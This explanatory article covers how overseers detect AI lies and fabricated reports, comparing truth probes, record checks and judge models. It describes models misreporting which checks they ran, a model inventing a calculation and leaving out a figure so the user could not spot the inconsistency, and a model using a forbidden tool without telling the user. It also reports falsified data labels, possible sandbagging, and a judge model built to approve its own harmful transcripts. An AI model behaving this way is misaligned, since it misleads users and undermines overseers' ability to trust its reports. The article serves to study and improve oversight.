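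OpenAI ran a similar test on tasks that would normally require a search tool, but without making one available. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as its successor, GPT-6 Astra. On a set of coding tasks, Sol made misleading claims four times as often, for example about which actions it had completed or which checks it had run. OpenAI selected the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and ran both tests without its usual instructions against this kind of deception, so the results don't measure how often such deception happens in normal use.

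Monitoring of real use produces much lower figures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that in less than 0.01% of monitored completions from internal use, the model gave seriously misleading accounts of how it had computed an answer. This figure counts only cases that the monitor caught and that were at least as severe as an example in the card. People who tried the model before its release did complain about overconfident claims, sometimes based on fabricated data. Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, review a draft of the card against internal records. According to the review, the draft understated measurements of Opus 5 making confident claims and later retracting them.

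Models seem to invent things less often in these tests, but they don't necessarily lie less often. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, that model is less likely than earlier ones to make up inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task. It is also more willing than recent Claude models to assert something it knows to be false when a system prompt asks it to and the harm seems low. A truth probe might therefore catch a larger share of its false statements than of an older model's.

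### Did the model know?

The Opus 5 card contains two examples whose outputs look alike. In both, the model gave a multiple-choice answer and an account of how it had reached that answer.

The first was a puzzle about folding a flat pattern into a cube. In its private reasoning, Opus 5 noted that the usual answer to such puzzles was B and decided to "go with B". It then told the user that only one option kept the diagonals consistent at the shared edges, although it had not compared the diagonals in its reasoning.

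In the second case, the model had to work out a company's net working capital. It calculated $3,300, which wasn't one of the options, so it tried to guess the answer key. It chose J and told the user that the calculation came to about $3,600. Its reasoning shows that it left out one of the figures because the user could have used that figure to spot the inconsistency.

Opus 5 believed that its second calculation gave a different number, so its account of the calculation was a lie on the belief-only definition. A good mismatch detector could catch it. In the cube puzzle, the model had at most a hunch that B was right, so a detector would find little mismatch between that belief and the answer. It could find more in the model's claim to have compared the diagonals, because the model had access to its own reasoning, which contained no such comparison.

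Many invented reports probably combine a claim about what the model did with a claim about the result, as Haiku did when it made up a cosine and claimed to have used a calculator. A model that writes "I ran the tests and all 212 passed" could represent the first claim as false without representing the second as either true or false. The gap in mismatch detectors is therefore somewhat less serious in practice, provided that the detector scores the two claims separately, because a single score for the whole sentence might hide the lie.

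Little published evidence shows what happens inside a model when it invents a result. Anthropic examined a case where Opus 5 fetched a web page with a tool it had been told not to use, and didn't tell the user. A system that translates activations into English described the model's activations with words including "deceptive" and "dishonest". Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 seemed aware that its reckless actions were transgressive as it took them. Both findings are about broken rules or reckless acts, and a model can know it is breaking a rule without having any view on whether a number it invented is true. The Opus 5 card does list fabricated data among the things Anthropic detected by analyzing the model's internals. So fabrication may sometimes leave a trace in the activations, but that trace isn't necessarily a belief that the fabricated claim is false.

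### Checking claims against records

An overseer can check whether an agent ran the tests without using a probe, by searching the log of the agent's commands for the test run and reading its output. For a citation, they can find the paper and check whether it supports the claim. These checks work equally well on lies, honest errors and bullshit, because they don't depend on what the model believed.

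An overseer who reruns the tests learns whether they pass, but won't notice a made-up report that happened to be right. The overseer can catch that with the command log, which shows whether the agent had any basis for its report.

In the invented log, the detector passed 98 assertions that the model made without belief. If half of them were true by luck, checking the facts would expose at most the 49 false ones. Checking records of the model's work could expose all 98, if the work should have left a record in each case.

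Records can also reveal falsified data. Apollo Research, which tests models for developers, gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Anyone who has the correct labels can find such errors without asking what the model believed. (Apollo doesn't treat Astra's low rate as strong evidence of good behaviour, partly because the model often remarked in its reasoning that it might be in a test.)

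Some claims can't be checked against an outside record. If an agent reports that it considered three designs and chose the simplest, the best evidence may be its written reasoning, as it was for the cube puzzle. But the model writes that reasoning itself, and OpenAI found that Astra has more control than earlier models over what it writes there, and that its reasoning contains less evidence of misbehaviour. Astra can also do many more tasks without written reasoning.

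Even a complete record of a model's actions may not show why it did something. OpenAI gives the example of a model that does badly at safety research. An overseer can't always tell from the record whether the model underperformed on purpose or couldn't do any better. To find out, the overseer still needs evidence of what the model believed.

### Asking a second model

When there are too many claims to check by hand, a developer can have another model read and judge the conversation. EleutherAI, an AI research group, compared this approach with probes in an August 2026 report on a lie-detection competition. The organisers used the belief-only definition of a lie. Their models came from three families and had 27 to 120 billion parameters, and some versions were fine-tuned to lie in different styles.

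EleutherAI's judge was Qwen 3.5 9B, which is smaller than any of the models it judged. It first answered the user's question without seeing the other model's reply. It then rewrote the reply as a list of factual claims, leaving out hedging and filler. Finally, it chose between "honest" and "deceptive" twice, with the order of the options swapped the second time so that a preference for the first option would cancel out.

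The table shows AUROCs on the competition's two validation sets, Iris and Notus, averaged over the three model families. The organisers supplied the simple judge and the three probes as baselines.

| Detector | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Simple judge | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Three probes | 0.56 to 0.75 | 0.52 to 0.57 |
| EleutherAI's judge | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| EleutherAI's judge with signals from the model's internals | 0.99 | 0.90 |

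The judge did much better than the probes, and adding internal signals helped only a little. EleutherAI suspects that this is partly because most of the lies were about general knowledge, so a judge could catch them by checking facts. The judge's instructions were to call a reply deceptive if it contained even one confident false claim. A judge that follows them will also flag honest errors, and EleutherAI accepts that it is reasonable to ask whether this is lie detection. But it helps an overseer who is worried about a model making things up, because the judge can flag a false claim even if the model had no belief about it. The competition's scores don't show how well the judge does this, because they measure lie detection.

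After the competition, EleutherAI also ran five linear probes on a wider collection of tests. Each probe did very well on some tests but reliably gave lies *lower* deception scores than honest answers on at least one.

A reversal like this would undermine even the reassuring part of the example with 1,000 assertions. Suppose that in a new setting the detector flags only 2% of the lies and 10% of everything else. It then leaves 904 assertions unflagged, of which 49, or 5.4%, are lies. This is slightly higher than the 5% rate in the whole log, so a quiet detector would be very weak evidence that the model is lying.

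### How a judge can catch an "I don't know"

A judge's success can also be misleading. EleutherAI asked Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions, five times each, and kept 60 that the model always got right and 60 that it always got wrong. EleutherAI then paired all 120 questions with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." The reply was false for the first 60 questions and true for the rest, so its wording alone could not show whether it was true.

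Three judges from different model families still told the two groups apart, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. To find out how, EleutherAI removed the reply and asked Qwen 3.5 9B whether it knew the answer itself. Qwen's response predicted Gemma's knowledge about as well as the judges had. Whether Qwen could answer correctly was a better predictor, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Among questions where the judge's own knowledge was the same, the judges did not do detectably better than chance. They were apparently using their own knowledge to guess what Gemma knew.

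This works because language models are trained on much of the same text. When one of the two models lacked the knowledge to answer a question, the other also lacked it about 96% of the time, compared with about 23% overall.

If a model makes up an answer to an obscure question, the judge probably doesn't know the answer either, so it can't show that the answer is wrong. It might still infer that a similar model is unlikely to know such a thing and mark the answer as unsupported. EleutherAI tested only denials of knowledge. Researchers could give judges the same 120 questions with confident answers and check whether the judges flag the answers Gemma couldn't have known.

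That kind of guess won't work when the two models have different information. A judge's general knowledge doesn't help it decide whether an agent read a private file or what a test run printed. To check those claims, the judge also needs the records.

### Weak judges and untrustworthy ones

A judge that is less capable than the model it checks may also accept bad arguments. FAR.AI trained a model to cheat on simple programming problems by writing code that passed only the one test case it was given. The model then added a dubious argument for not writing a general solution. The judge, Llama-3.1-8b-instruct, accepted the code even when its instructions included a warning about this trick.

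A stronger judge may not be trustworthy. The same team built a model that judged the safety of almost all transcripts accurately, but always approved its own when they contained help with biological weapons. It could recognise its own transcripts without a label. Judges may also share the blind spots of the models they assess. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes this criticism of Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model, where most of the evaluators came from the same family as the model under test. Anthropic again relied heavily on Claude models to review Opus 5's training transcripts and score its behaviour.

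Developers can make some of these problems easier by deciding in advance what to record. They could have agents run tests through a tool that keeps a log the agents can't edit, and require a quotation with every citation. A judge would then only need to compare the report with the log, which a weaker model can often do.

A truth probe won't cover everything that overseers rely on. EleutherAI's researchers used coding agents for much of their own work, and noticed that a report could mislead through how the agent weighed the evidence or what it left out. If an agent runs ten experiments and describes only the three that support its conclusion, every sentence may match the log. A judge could notice the missing seven by reading the whole log. To decide whether the agent had a good reason to leave them out, the judge would have to understand the research about as well as the agent did.
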